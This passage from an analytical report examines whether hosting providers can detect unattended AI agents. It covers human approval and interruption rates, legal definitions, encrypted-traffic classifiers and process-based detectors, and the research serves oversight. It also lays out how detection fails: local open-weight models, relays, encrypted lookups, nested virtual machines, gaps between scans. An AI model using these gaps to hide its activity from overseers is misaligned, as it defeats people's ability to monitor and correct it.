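But raters can agree on a grade that doesn't capture supervision. Cihon and colleagues describe Dream Team and an application built on GraphRAG as each having one sub-agent that requires a person, while the sub-agents that do the work run without one. Yet the GraphRAG application received the lowest autonomy grade for human involvement and Dream Team the highest, although the scheme has a middle grade for mixtures. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying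 several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after each mouse click, but they leave the answer to a finer analysis of which actions require approval.

A hosting provider seldom sees source code, so it could use the method only if the customer handed over the code or did the scoring and reported the result. The provider would then need some assurance that the program on its machine was the one inspected, with the same setting. Even that would not be enough for AutoGen Studio and Composio, platforms on which users build their own agents with varying degrees of autonomy, because the provider could not tell from the platform's code which of the available options a particular user had chosen.

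### How often people approve and interrupt

Model companies can measure how closely people supervise agents in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers built on Anthropic's model API. New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions.

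Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between start and stop. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but an interruption shows only that somebody was there in that turn. In the other 91%, the user may have been reading along or away. Half of all turns lasted 45 seconds or less, which left little time to step away, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes.

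Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million individual tool calls by agents that customers had built themselves. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none, but was nearly always right when it classified them as having none. The 73% is therefore an upper limit, and at least a quarter of the calls probably had no visible human involvement.

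A person who approves an agent's requests may not be paying attention to them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The 97% is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

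The testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own at risk, so they may have been more careless than people at work. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces manual approval. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests wear people down but wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims, especially those about attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. Still, the artificial setting alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 17% to 5% within the same experiment.

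Auto mode, the product in question, complicates the definition further because a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous, reviews each tool call in the person's place. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. A law that counted only a person's approval as attendance would favour human review, which did far worse in this test. But if the law accepted any approval, an agent could count as attended when only a program was reviewing its actions.

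Interactive sessions can also be unsupervised. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), there is pressure to skip these requests because the person reviewing each command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Nuro, one company the paper describes, runs research agents overnight and receives finished code changes for review in the morning. This is close to job D, since the work is unattended but a person examines the result before accepting it.

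Anthropic advises governments to focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene, and not to require a person to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in this advice, though its data give it some support. As a legal test, "in a position to intervene" needs a time limit. The shop's owner can always switch off the machine, but doing so at 9 a.m. won't restore an order database that the agent deleted at 3 a.m.

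Anthropic could produce these figures because Claude Code is its own product. It can follow a session from beginning to end and count approvals, interruptions and mode changes. For agents that others build on its API, it sees the prompts and the conversation so far, but cannot reliably link separate requests into one session and may miss a person who reviews the result later. A hosting provider that looks at a rented machine from outside sees neither the conversation nor the approvals.

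### Rules that already define human absence

EU financial law addresses much the same question for trading. The MiFID II directive defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm determines such things as the timing, price or quantity of an order "with limited or no human intervention", as quoted in *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), human intervention is limited or absent if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders according to parameters set in advance. The test therefore depends on what the system decides, whether or not a trader is present.

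ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) counts trading as algorithmic even when a trader must authorise orders before they go to the exchange, because an algorithm still set the orders' terms. A program that only identifies trading opportunities is outside the definition, as long as no algorithm then executes the trade. By analogy, job D would fall on the same side as job C, since the programmer approves a patch that the model wrote. An agent that only suggested a fix and left the programmer to write it would fall on the other side.

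This approach avoids the problem of nominal supervision by giving supervision no weight, but the resulting category is broad. ESMA observes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. Applied to the cloud, the same approach would make "unattended" mean little more than "automated", and only the definition of an agent would distinguish agents from ordinary workloads.

EU law also has a narrower category, high-frequency trading, defined partly by message rate. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique*, which keeps the EU definition, describes it as trading with infrastructure that minimises delay, no human intervention "for individual trades or orders", and a high rate of messages. The Commission set that rate at an average of two messages a second for any one financial instrument, or four a second for all instruments on a trading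 venue. Venues must give a firm estimates of its message rate on request, so an outside company can measure this part of the definition.

Office software companies needed a definition to decide what to charge customers who use bots to fill in forms and move data between programs. Microsoft calls a bot "attended" if it works alongside a person on the same workstation and that person's explicit actions trigger it. Every other bot is unattended and needs its own licence. For example, a macro that forwards a message when an employee clicks a button is attended, but one that recognises the message and forwards it by itself is unattended. Ten employees whose bots send out Excel reports at midnight need ten unattended licences.

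Under Microsoft's guidance for Power Automate, its tool for building such bots, automation can also count as unattended even if it needs a person's approval. *Attended and unattended scenarios* describes unattended automation as free of human decisions except in approval flows, where the approver is technically a "third party" to the automation. Like the trading rules, this guidance would put jobs C and D together.

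Office automation also has a technical check that trading lacks. According to Microsoft's *Run unattended desktop flows*, an unattended run needs a machine with all users signed out, and it may fail if someone logs in partway through. UiPath's *According to License*, which covers an older version of its product, restricts attended robots instead. They cannot run behind a locked screen, and the central control server cannot start them. UiPath also ties an attended licence to a named user and an unattended one to the machine, counted by the number of jobs that can run at once. These checks establish only whether a user has an open session, so a robot would still pass as attended if its user started it, left the screen unlocked and went to a meeting.

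In 2026 Anthropic came close to drawing a similar line through agents. It announced that from 15 June, subscribers would draw on a separate monthly credit when they used its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, or `claude -p`, the command that runs Claude Code without its interactive screen. The interactive product would keep its existing limits. Zed, which makes a code editor, told its users that the credit would range from $20 to $200 depending on the plan, and that Claude Code used through Zed would count against it. A programmer who read every line in Zed would therefore have been on the automated side. The split depended on which software a request came through, since Anthropic could observe that.

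Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to start. Under the looser standard in Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage" of both Claude Code and the Agent SDK. This wording might exclude industrial-scale use of agents, but it doesn't address whether anyone is present.

The table applies the three rules to four situations, assuming a timer would start Claude Code with `claude -p`. In the trading column, a code change stands in for an order.

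| Situation | EU algorithmic trading | Microsoft's bot licence | Anthropic's planned split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job C: timer starts it, no approval | limited or no intervention | unattended | automated |
| Job D: timer starts it, a person approves pushes | limited or no intervention | unattended | automated |
| A person starts the interactive agent on a workstation and leaves | limited or no intervention | unclear | interactive |
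| A person types `claude -p` on a workstation and watches | limited or no intervention | attended | automated |

None of the three separates job C from job D. Anthropic's split would also have classed the agent that somebody abandoned as interactive and the one that somebody watched as automated. That may be acceptable in a price list meant to recover costs, but a duty concerned with agents that nobody watches needs the opposite classification.

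### Whether a provider can detect a person

Logins don't reliably show whether a person is present. A provider has a record of who signs in to the customer's account, and it can see a remote connection to a rented machine. But a programmer can connect, start an agent, disconnect and leave it running, and the programmer who approves job D's pushes may never log in to the machine. The sign-in check works for office bots because they need a Windows desktop session, which an agent that runs commands on a server doesn't need.

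Keystrokes would be better evidence that someone is there. The provider would normally have to look inside the guest to record them, although the timing of small packets on a remote connection might suggest that someone is typing. But the typing may have nothing to do with the agent, and a person who is watching attentively won't type anything if they see no reason to step in. If users interrupt in only 5% to 9% of turns, most watched turns would look the same as unwatched ones.

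A provider may be unable to recognise approval messages, although they seem more promising. *Auto Mode*, a guide to Claude Code, describes how the agent can forward a permission request to Telegram or Discord, where the user answers "yes" or "no" from a phone. The provider would see an encrypted connection to a chat service, as it would from any server that posts alerts to its owner. Claude Code can also pause at a tool call and wait for an outside system to decide. The guide's examples are a Slack bot, an approval dashboard and a gate in a build pipeline, and at least the last could approve the call with no person involved. So even a provider that could read a "yes" would not know whether a person had written it.

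Timing is the remaining clue. Suppose job D finishes its patch at 2:20 a.m. and the push goes out at 8:40 a.m., when the programmer gets to work. The gap suggests that the job waited for someone, but a script that holds all changes until morning would produce the same gap, as would an AutoGen agent with a delayed automatic reply. A job that does wait for approval may also show no noticeable gap, if the programmer is awake and approves at once.

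If commands follow one another faster than anyone could read them, nobody is approving them one at a time. But a person may have approved them in advance. Anthropic found that by June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A user with such a rule may still be watching every command as it runs. The records that could show which mode the agent ran in and who answered its requests belong to the customer or to the company that makes the agent.

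## Network traffic as evidence of an agent

A hosting provider may have no access to a customer's prompts or approvals, but it carries all traffic to and from the machines it rents out. Job C, the agent that repairs the shop's tests, may call a language model dozens of times a night. If another company hosts the model, each call crosses the provider's network.

### How a provider recognises a model API

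When job C calls a model API, the rented machine first queries a name server for the numerical address of the API's domain name. It connects to that address and sends an unencrypted message called the Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods the program supports. The message normally also includes the name of the server the program is trying to reach, because one address can serve many websites. The two machines then establish a key, and the rented machine sends the prompt encrypted.

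The provider can check at each step whether a machine is contacting a model company. It usually runs the name server that its customers' machines use by default, so it can log the lookup. It can also read the server's name in the Client Hello. Some model companies publish the address ranges of their APIs so that customers can let the traffic through their firewalls, and the provider can compare the destination address with those ranges.

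DNS lookups are the easiest of these for a cloud provider to lose, because a customer can send encrypted queries to another company's name server. Even a machine with default settings caches each answer for a while, so one lookup may precede a single call or several hundred.

An address is ambiguous when a model company uses a content delivery network, a company whose machines answer for thousands of websites. The same address may then lead to a model API or to an unrelated site, such as a newspaper. The server name in the Client Hello shows which site the program is contacting, unless both sides support Encrypted Client Hello, a newer extension that hides the name. If the customer also encrypts its DNS lookups, the provider learns only that the machine contacted a delivery network, which most machines do every day.

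All of this may happen without the customer trying to hide anything. Companies set up relays deliberately, but often for mundane reasons, such as keeping the passwords for model APIs in one place or capping what each department spends. If the shop's relay runs at another hosting company, the provider sees job C contact an unremarkable server. If the relay runs on the provider's own network, the provider can see the relay call a model API but may not know which of the shop's machines prompted each call. Commercial aggregators are easier to recognise because their addresses are public, although the provider still doesn't learn which model the customer used.

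The largest cloud companies also sell access to models, and they bill customers for using them, which gives these companies better evidence than network traffic. If a customer runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on the same machine as the agent, the agent makes no outside calls to the model. If the model runs on a second rented machine, the calls cross the provider's network but go to a private address that isn't on any list.

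### What a call to a model proves

A recognised call shows that a workload uses a model, but not that it is an agent. Job B, the fixed script that asks a model to summarise the night's failures, contacts the same address as job C and may use the same password and software library. A program that translates the shop's product descriptions or sorts its customers' complaints might do the same.

Counting the calls helps only a little, because the count mostly reflects how much work there was. Job B makes one call, and job C might make sixty. But job F, which follows a fixed path, makes at least two for each failed test, so forty failures produce at least eighty, and the translation program could make ten thousand in an evening.

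The absence of model calls doesn't rule out an agent either. A provider that looked only for model calls would flag job B and miss a rented machine that edits code on instructions from Cursor's cloud.

Destination is still somewhat useful as a first filter, because many workloads never contact a model. But it rules out fewer workloads as more ordinary programs do. Bollinger and colleagues observe that traffic to the leading model companies is now so common among developers that its volume alone isn't a reliable signal, and that odd patterns stand out only when their scale or timing is unusual.

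### The case for watching model services

Bollinger and colleagues nevertheless place this traffic near the top of their list of twelve traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. They rate connections to model services medium for feasibility and high for value. Their reason is that a few companies run most of the advanced models, because of the hardware these models need. A cybersecurity director they interviewed said that running one of the most capable models takes at least eight to sixteen specialised chips, and seventy-two or more for some designs.

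The hardware argument is plausible for the most capable models, but there is little evidence that monitoring works. That evidence comes from four interviews about infrastructure, and the interviewees disagreed. A software engineer who builds AI products thought it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, and would monitor both the same way. Bollinger and colleagues also write mainly for outside analysts working from public information. A hosting provider can collect the traffic far more easily than they can, but has no advantage in interpreting it.

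The same list includes activity at a non-human pace, such as code changes that continue for days or posts less than a millisecond apart. Bollinger and colleagues rate this signal as low-value because it is easy to mimic. In a data centre, it would also flag ordinary scheduled jobs.

Traffic volume doesn't reliably distinguish an agent from an ordinary workload either. By one estimate, a very active agent might produce five million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. That is about 20 megabytes of text, at roughly four characters per token. Repeated prompts and the extra data sent with each token would multiply that figure, but the nightly backup of a large order database could still be much larger.

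Where the signal appears depends on how the agent is deployed. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four types of deployment from the viewpoint of an outside analyst. The last column of the table adds the viewpoint of a hosting provider.

| Type of deployment | What an outside analyst could see | What the hosting provider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted enterprise agent: an organisation runs the loop and tools in its own cloud account and buys the model's output | almost nothing, unless a log or dashboard leaks | calls from the customer's machines, unless the model runs in the same cloud |
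| Agent embedded in a vendor's online product | the vendor's general security record | calls from the vendor's machines, with many clients' work mixed together |
| Hybrid: loop, tools and files on a machine the user controls, model elsewhere | lookups of model services and connections to them | the same, if the machine is a rented one |
| Fully local: open-weight model, loop and tools on the user's own hardware | almost nothing | no calls to a model company, even if the user rents the hardware |

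The signal is clearest for the hybrid type, where every step of the model's reasoning requires an outgoing request. It disappears for the fully local type, which someone trying to avoid detection would choose. Several interviewees played down this gap because models that run on consumer hardware reason poorly. That reason hardly applies to a hosting provider, whose customers can rent much larger machines by the hour.

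An engineer with a background in security operations said of software that flags unusual behaviour on servers and in browsers that "we never really succeeded at that". Human-written signatures of known threats had worked better, according to the engineer. Research on encrypted traffic takes a related approach, using classifiers that learn patterns from labelled recordings.

### Why agent traffic comes in bursts

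Encryption hides what packets contain but leaves their size, direction and timing visible. In job C, the loop sends the context to the model in a burst of outgoing data. After a pause, the model's reply arrives as a stream of small packets. Then a tool runs. There may be little or no traffic while the shop's test suite runs, but if the tool downloads a library, data arrives from a new address. The next burst carries the result back to the model.

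*ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern in a run of Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. Bursts appeared near the start of each step, and the traffic in them depended on which tool the agent used. During a web search, most of the traffic went to DeepSeek, which ran the search for the agent. When the agent fetched a specific page, the machine looked up a new domain name and downloaded the content from another site.

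Job F would produce much the same alternation, because its script also calls a model, applies the answer and runs the tests. The size of the outgoing bursts might distinguish job C from job F. If job C resends its history as Codex does, its bursts should grow during the run, while job F's should stay about the same size. But Li and colleagues did not test this idea, and growing bursts alone would not identify an agent, because an ordinary chatbot also resends its history.

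### What classifiers recover from encrypted traffic

The best-known result comes from Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*. Their system, AgentPrint, monitors the encrypted connection between a person and an agent that runs elsewhere. It counts the packets and bytes in each short slice of time and feeds the counts to a neural network. The network identified which of 50 agents the person was using with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. AgentPrint scored 0.924 when identifying five broad kinds of agent behaviour.

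Zhang and colleagues chose prompts that made each agent use its special abilities, because an email-writing agent that answers a casual health question produces generic traffic. The scores therefore describe agents at their most distinctive. A bigger problem for a hosting provider is that AgentPrint analyzes traffic between a user and an agent. Nobody is connected to job C while it works, so that traffic doesn't exist.

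They present their result as a threat to privacy. They used the agents that 49 real participants preferred to guess each person's broad occupational group, and one of their three guesses was right 69.1% of the time. A provider that classified traffic in enough detail to identify its customers' agents might learn similar things about those customers.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) studied the connection between a program and a model, which is closer to the kind a provider carries. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models a hundred times, and a classifier identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for each model). Bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction, carried most of the information. In a smaller test, burst statistics alone gave 94.2% accuracy,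 compared with 95.7% for all 168 measurements. The classifier also inferred which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent, such as a request for code or for a summary. Using only the model's replies, it was right 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded 2,838 runs in which teams of two to five agents worked on ten kinds of task, including fixing bugs and reviewing contracts. A classifier given all the measurements identified the kind of task about 85% of the time. When they removed the measurements of packet size and data volume, leaving mainly the timing and order of the exchanges, accuracy fell to 54.0% for teams whose members all talked to one another and 58.7% for teams with a central planner, still far above the 10% expected from guessing. The second result is more interesting to a provider because an agent's loop differs from a fixed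 script in the order of its steps, not the size of its packets.

The classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when it was trained on one way of organising a team and tested on the other, even with all the measurements restored. All the agents used the same small model, which the researchers ran on their own server. They recorded the traffic inside that server, without the delays of a real network. A provider would have to handle many more ways of organising agents, under worse conditions.

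The recordings in ANT come closest to what a cloud provider would see. Li and colleagues ran three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Qwen Code) with five models on two servers rented from Alibaba Cloud. The 3,114 runs covered 20 tasks in five scenarios: coding and data work, general questions, scientific evidence, operating applications, and cybersecurity misuse. The researchers hid the addresses and tested 13 existing methods on the remaining data, mostly the direction, timing and length of packets.

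The methods' accuracy in identifying the scenario ranged from 0.431 to 0.727. Across all the methods, 35.1% of the runs that assessed scientific evidence were mislabelled as general questions, since both kinds of run involve searching, reading and writing an answer. Eight methods were also used to identify each individual step from 47 possibilities, and none exceeded an accuracy of 0.462. Li and colleagues split the runs of each task at random between training and testing, so these results are for tasks that also appeared in the training data.

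ANT also suggests that destination and shape work better together. Average accuracy on the scenarios rose by 5.6 percentage points when Li and colleagues retrained eight of the methods on model calls alone, and fell by 4.3 points when they left those calls out. A provider that recognised the model company's address could pick out the model calls and study them separately.

In the third test, the methods had to separate malicious runs from harmless ones. The test set had 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones, so a program that called every run harmless would be right 90.4% of the time. All 13 methods had an accuracy above 0.90, but seven of them missed more than half of the malicious runs. One of these, AWF, found only three and was also right 90.4% of the time. Deep Fingerprinting did better, finding 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagging about 1% of the harmless runs, but with only 20 malicious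 runs, each one changes the detection rate by five percentage points.

Four methods caught nearly every attack on a website, which involves scanning and other conspicuous network activity. The same four caught no runs in which an agent tried to break out of a restricted environment or wrote malicious code, which produces much the same network traffic as writing any other code.

All of these results concern telling one agent, model or task from another. ANT contains only agent runs. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded only traffic to models, and they assumed that the observer already knew where each interaction began and ended. AgentPrint's hardest test added unfamiliar agents but no ordinary programs. None of the comparisons included a cron job, a build pipeline or a behavioural twin (an ordinary program whose processes and connections look like an agent's but which talks to a service that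 isn't a model). A classifier trained to choose among only ten models would have to label the shop's nightly backup as one of them. An F1 of 0.866 for naming an agent therefore doesn't measure how often a classifier would mistake job A or job B for job C.

### Agents compared with crawlers and scripted browsers

Websites have long tried to recognise automated visitors, and two studies from 2026 included ordinary automation. When an agent on a rented machine visits a website, the hosting provider can observe the outgoing traffic, while the website receives it and can decrypt it.

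Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a seven-page test site with buttons, forms and a quiz. They sent six agents through it 30 times each: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and the agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirty people made the same visit. They also ran 30 sessions each of Nutch, Heritrix and Scrapy, which are conventional crawlers (programs that follow links and copy pages). They trained a classifier on 29 sessions of each kind of visitor and tested it on the remaining session of each, repeating this until every session had been tested.

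The crawlers were the easiest visitors to identify, with F1 scores of at least 0.984 from request timing alone and 1 from either the connection set-up or the headers, the lines of information sent with each web request. Kang and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 100%, but this covers only the agents and people because it relies on mouse and keyboard events, which the crawlers never produce.

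The crawlers differed from the agents in a way unrelated to agency, so this comparison is less useful to a provider than it looks. All six agents operated a real browser based on Chrome. The crawlers ran no JavaScript (the code that makes pages interactive), used older versions of the web's protocol, and each sent one or two unchanging forms of the Client Hello. The classifier could separate the two groups just by recognising a browser. The crawlers also had a different task, since they followed links from the home page at their default settings, while the agents were told to visit seven pages in order.

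A price-checking bot that operates Chrome from a fixed script would probably look more like the agents, while an agent that fetches pages with a plain download command would look more like a crawler. Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that the general assistants ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity typically retrieve pages this second way, through simple requests like those of cURL, a standard download program.

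Fayolle and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They sent 12 tools to a set of test sites. Six were agents, three were simple download programs, and three were frameworks for scripting a real browser (Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer). They also visited the sites themselves in Chrome and Firefox. After they removed failed visits, 1,383 remained. They left the download programs out of the final classification task, which was to identify the tool behind each visit.

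The table gives the accuracy that each study reached with each kind of information. Kang and colleagues' first three figures include the crawlers.

| Information available to the website | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues | Could a hosting provider see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address the visit came from | not tested alone | 0.596 | yes, but it is the provider's own address |
| Timing of requests | 0.857 | not tested | roughly, from the timing of packets |
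| Set-up of the encrypted connection | 0.767, with some later protocol settings | 0.454 | the Client Hello, but not the later settings |
| Request headers | 0.820 | included in the next row | no |
| Browser properties, such as screen size | not tested | 0.931 | no |
| Mouse, keyboard and page events | 1.000 | not tested | no |
| Everything together | 1.000 | 0.993 | no |

The near-perfect figures depend on information that only the website receives. For example, a page can usually identify a scripted browser by reading a browser setting called "webdriver". OpenAI's agent sends signed headers that identify it, but encryption hides those from the provider too.

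Fayolle and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.806 by combining the address with the Client Hello. A provider couldn't match that, because the addresses mainly helped separate agents running in their makers' clouds from tools running on the researchers' own machines. On the provider's network, every workload has one of the provider's addresses.

The Client Hello is then the main clue left from that study, but it doesn't distinguish agents well from other browser traffic. Agents that ran on the researchers' machines shared their Client Hello patterns with scripted Chrome and with the researchers' own browsing, because the message depends mostly on the browser. Among Kang and colleagues' agents, the clearest difference was the order in which the browser listed its preferred encryption methods. Chrome changes this order depending on whether the processor has built-in support for one of the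 methods, so a provider that relied on it would probably be detecting differences in its own hardware rather than in the agents.

Timing looks more promising, since Kang and colleagues reached 0.857 with it and a provider can observe something close to it. But it worked only on complete visits, and the average F1 score after the first few requests was around 0.3. Timing also identified people poorly, with an F1 of 0.542, and they warn that it may shift with the task, the website and the version of the agent. Neither study tested timing on agents and scripted browsers doing the same job.

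A website can also test its visitors. In Fayolle and colleagues' experiment, a puzzle from the company Prosopo and Cloudflare's Turnstile check stopped all three scripting frameworks, but OpenClaw passed both. Such a test comes closer to separating agents from fixed scripts than anything in the packets does, although people also pass it, and so would a script written to solve that particular puzzle. A provider that only carries the traffic cannot run such a test because it has no web page to put it on.

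A fingerprint that works well for one agent may not work for another. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls and keystrokes of agents that were shopping and answering questions online. They assumed the website already knew its visitor was an agent and tried to identify which of 14 models the agent used. When they trained and tested a classifier on the same agent loop, F1 scores for individual models reached 0.96. When they trained it on one loop and tested it on another, it did little better than chance. Training on both loops raised the average score to between 0.74 and 0.81.

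A hosting provider can't see those clicks, but it would have the same problem with any fingerprint specific to one pairing of model and loop. Customers can write their own loops and switch models at will, so the provider's examples would always be incomplete. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could at least detect that a model was missing from its training data. The classifier scored above 0.60 for most models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it scored below chance on three of the four sets of tasks for Seed-2.0-Lite, which was one of the easiest models to identify when it was in the training data.

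## Processes and tool use inside the machine

Anyone with access inside job C's machine can see which program opened each connection and which commands it ran. The operating system keeps a table of running processes that records which process started which. While job C repairs a test, the table would show the agent loop, a shell started by the loop, and a series of short-lived programs started by the shell to search files, run tests and push changes. Canale and Soulis argue that this pattern isn't distinctive enough to identify an agent, although it looks far more distinctive than a stream of encrypted packets.

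### The behavioural-twin argument

They divide everything an observer could record about a running program into identity and behaviour. Identity is any text that names a particular product or service, such as the program's publisher, a package name, or the domain name of a server it contacts. Behaviour is everything else, including the shape of the process tree, the files the program touches, and the number, timing and volume of its connections. The names of generic tools such as `python.exe` count as behaviour because they show what kind of program is running but not which product it is.

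A detector that relies only on behaviour cannot distinguish an agent from an ordinary program that behaves identically. It receives the same input from both and returns the same verdict, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the ordinary program.

Canale and Soulis call this statement trivial, and logically it is. It matters only if twins exist, and they are easy to make. Suppose an agent keeps a connection to a model API open and passes commands to a shell. Replacing the model API with a public index of software packages produces an ordinary automation script with the same process tree and connection pattern. Near-twins are already common. For example, `npm install`, the standard command for installing JavaScript packages, downloads files over an encrypted connection and can run the packages' set-up scripts in a shell.

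Canale and Soulis concede that real agents and automation may differ in ways that a richer detector could measure. For example, a model's reply arrives as a stream of small pieces, and an agent's next command tends to follow the end of that stream. Both features count as behaviour under their definition, so the argument doesn't rule out a detector that uses them.

### Twenty-four workloads on one laptop

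Canale and Soulis tested the argument on a Windows 11 laptop with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine ordinary workloads. They started each one, waited eight seconds, observed it for 24 seconds and stopped it. They ran the whole set five times with a normal user's rights and five times with an administrator's.

The synthetic agents were short Python, Node.js and PowerShell programs that only imitated an agent's footprint. A typical one kept a connection to a real model API open, sent a request with an invalid key every five seconds, and each time passed a harmless command to a shell. The API rejected every request, so no model chose any of the commands. Some programs used an aggregator, a relay or a stand-in for a local model, one drove a browser, and one contacted its API only intermittently.

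The three AI components were a program that loaded a module with a name like that of a library for running models, an MCP server on its own, and a client that called a model API but had no tools. Of the nine ordinary workloads, three were twins, which ran the agents' own scripts against two package indexes and Microsoft Graph, a service for Microsoft's business customers. Five were programming tasks, such as running `npm install`, copying a repository and building a program. The ninth repeatedly ran `git` in a shell that had inherited a setting for a model service's address, but it didn't contact a model.

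The researchers compared four detectors. The first looked only for the names of known products. The second, a structural rule, flagged any interpreter (a program such as Python that runs scripts) that had an encrypted web connection and a shell among its child or grandchild processes. The third applied that rule to all processes. The fourth, their own program Agent Detector, also checked whether the remote service was in a catalogue of 184 model-service entries and looked at settings, installed software and past activity.

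The table shows what each detector flagged in most of the five normal-user runs. Precision, which excludes the AI components, is the share of flagged workloads that were agents, and recall is the share of agents flagged.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Ordinary workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components flagged (of 3) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product names | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
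| Structural rule, interpreters only | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Structural rule, any process | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both structural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. They also missed the agent with the local model and the one that controlled a browser. The broader rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop, which were already running on the laptop.

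Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs, and with administrator rights it missed one of them every time. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program after seeing it fail on the same test set. One early version flagged the ninth ordinary workload as an agent, and the next version missed all four agents whose model services shared addresses with other websites, so those five cases are no longer independent tests. The 95% confidence intervals for precision overlap, at 0.39 to 0.91 for the first structural rule and 0.74 to 1.00 for Agent Detector. Nine ordinary workloads are also far too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

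Agent Detector flagged all three AI components, although they are not agents. This matters more for a legal duty than for an employer, who may be glad to know about them. If flagging them counted as a mistake, Agent Detector's precision would be 0.80, and that of the structural rules would be 0.64 and 0.67.

None of the nine ordinary workloads contacted a model, so the experiment contained nothing like job B or job F. It shows that the identity of the remote service can separate job C from job A. Jobs B and F contact the same service as job C, so this evidence can't separate job C from them.

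### What a periodic scan misses

In normal use, Agent Detector scans a laptop once an hour. It can miss an agent that finishes between scans, reaches its model through a service missing from the catalogue, or runs inside a virtual machine on the laptop.

Agent Detector can also lose track of an agent it has identified. When many websites share an address, it works out which one a program is using from the domain names that Windows has recently looked up, but Windows keeps each name only for a set time. Canale and Soulis ran agents that held one connection open to each of four such services, scanned them every 15 seconds for six minutes, and repeated the test three times. All the agents stayed connected to the end, but Agent Detector could not attribute any connection after 295 seconds. For OpenAI's API, attribution lasted 55 seconds in one repetition, ten seconds in another, and failed from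 the start in the third. The problem doesn't arise with Anthropic's API, which has its own published address range.

Another test used an agent that called Anthropic's API every ten seconds and kept each connection open for five seconds. In 40 scans at random moments over about seven minutes, Agent Detector detected the agent 15 times, or 38% (95% confidence interval 23% to 54%). Most of these detections showed only that a program was connected to a model. Four of the 40 scans produced the stronger finding, a model connection and a shell at the same instant.

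### From a managed laptop to a rented server

The twin argument applies to a cloud host unchanged, since it holds for any observer and any operating system. Near-twins may be even more common there, because build servers install packages all day.

The detector itself transfers less well to rented cloud machines. An employer can install it with full rights and deny employees the administrator rights needed to remove it, but on a rented virtual machine the customer is the administrator. Canale and Soulis accept that a determined administrator can defeat a program of this kind.

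In one of the extra tests, an agent ran in a small Linux virtual machine on the laptop. None of the four detectors found it, because its processes and connections did not appear in Windows's own tables. A provider looking at a rented machine from outside is in a similar position.

The names in the provider's own lookup log wouldn't expire after five minutes, which gives the provider one advantage. But the log would identify only the machine that looked up a name, not the process.

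Agent Detector responds to a finding by showing the user a notice about the employer's AI policy, which the user must acknowledge. This response would also have to change, because nobody would be logged in to job C's machine at two in the morning to read the notice.

### Tool use as a signal

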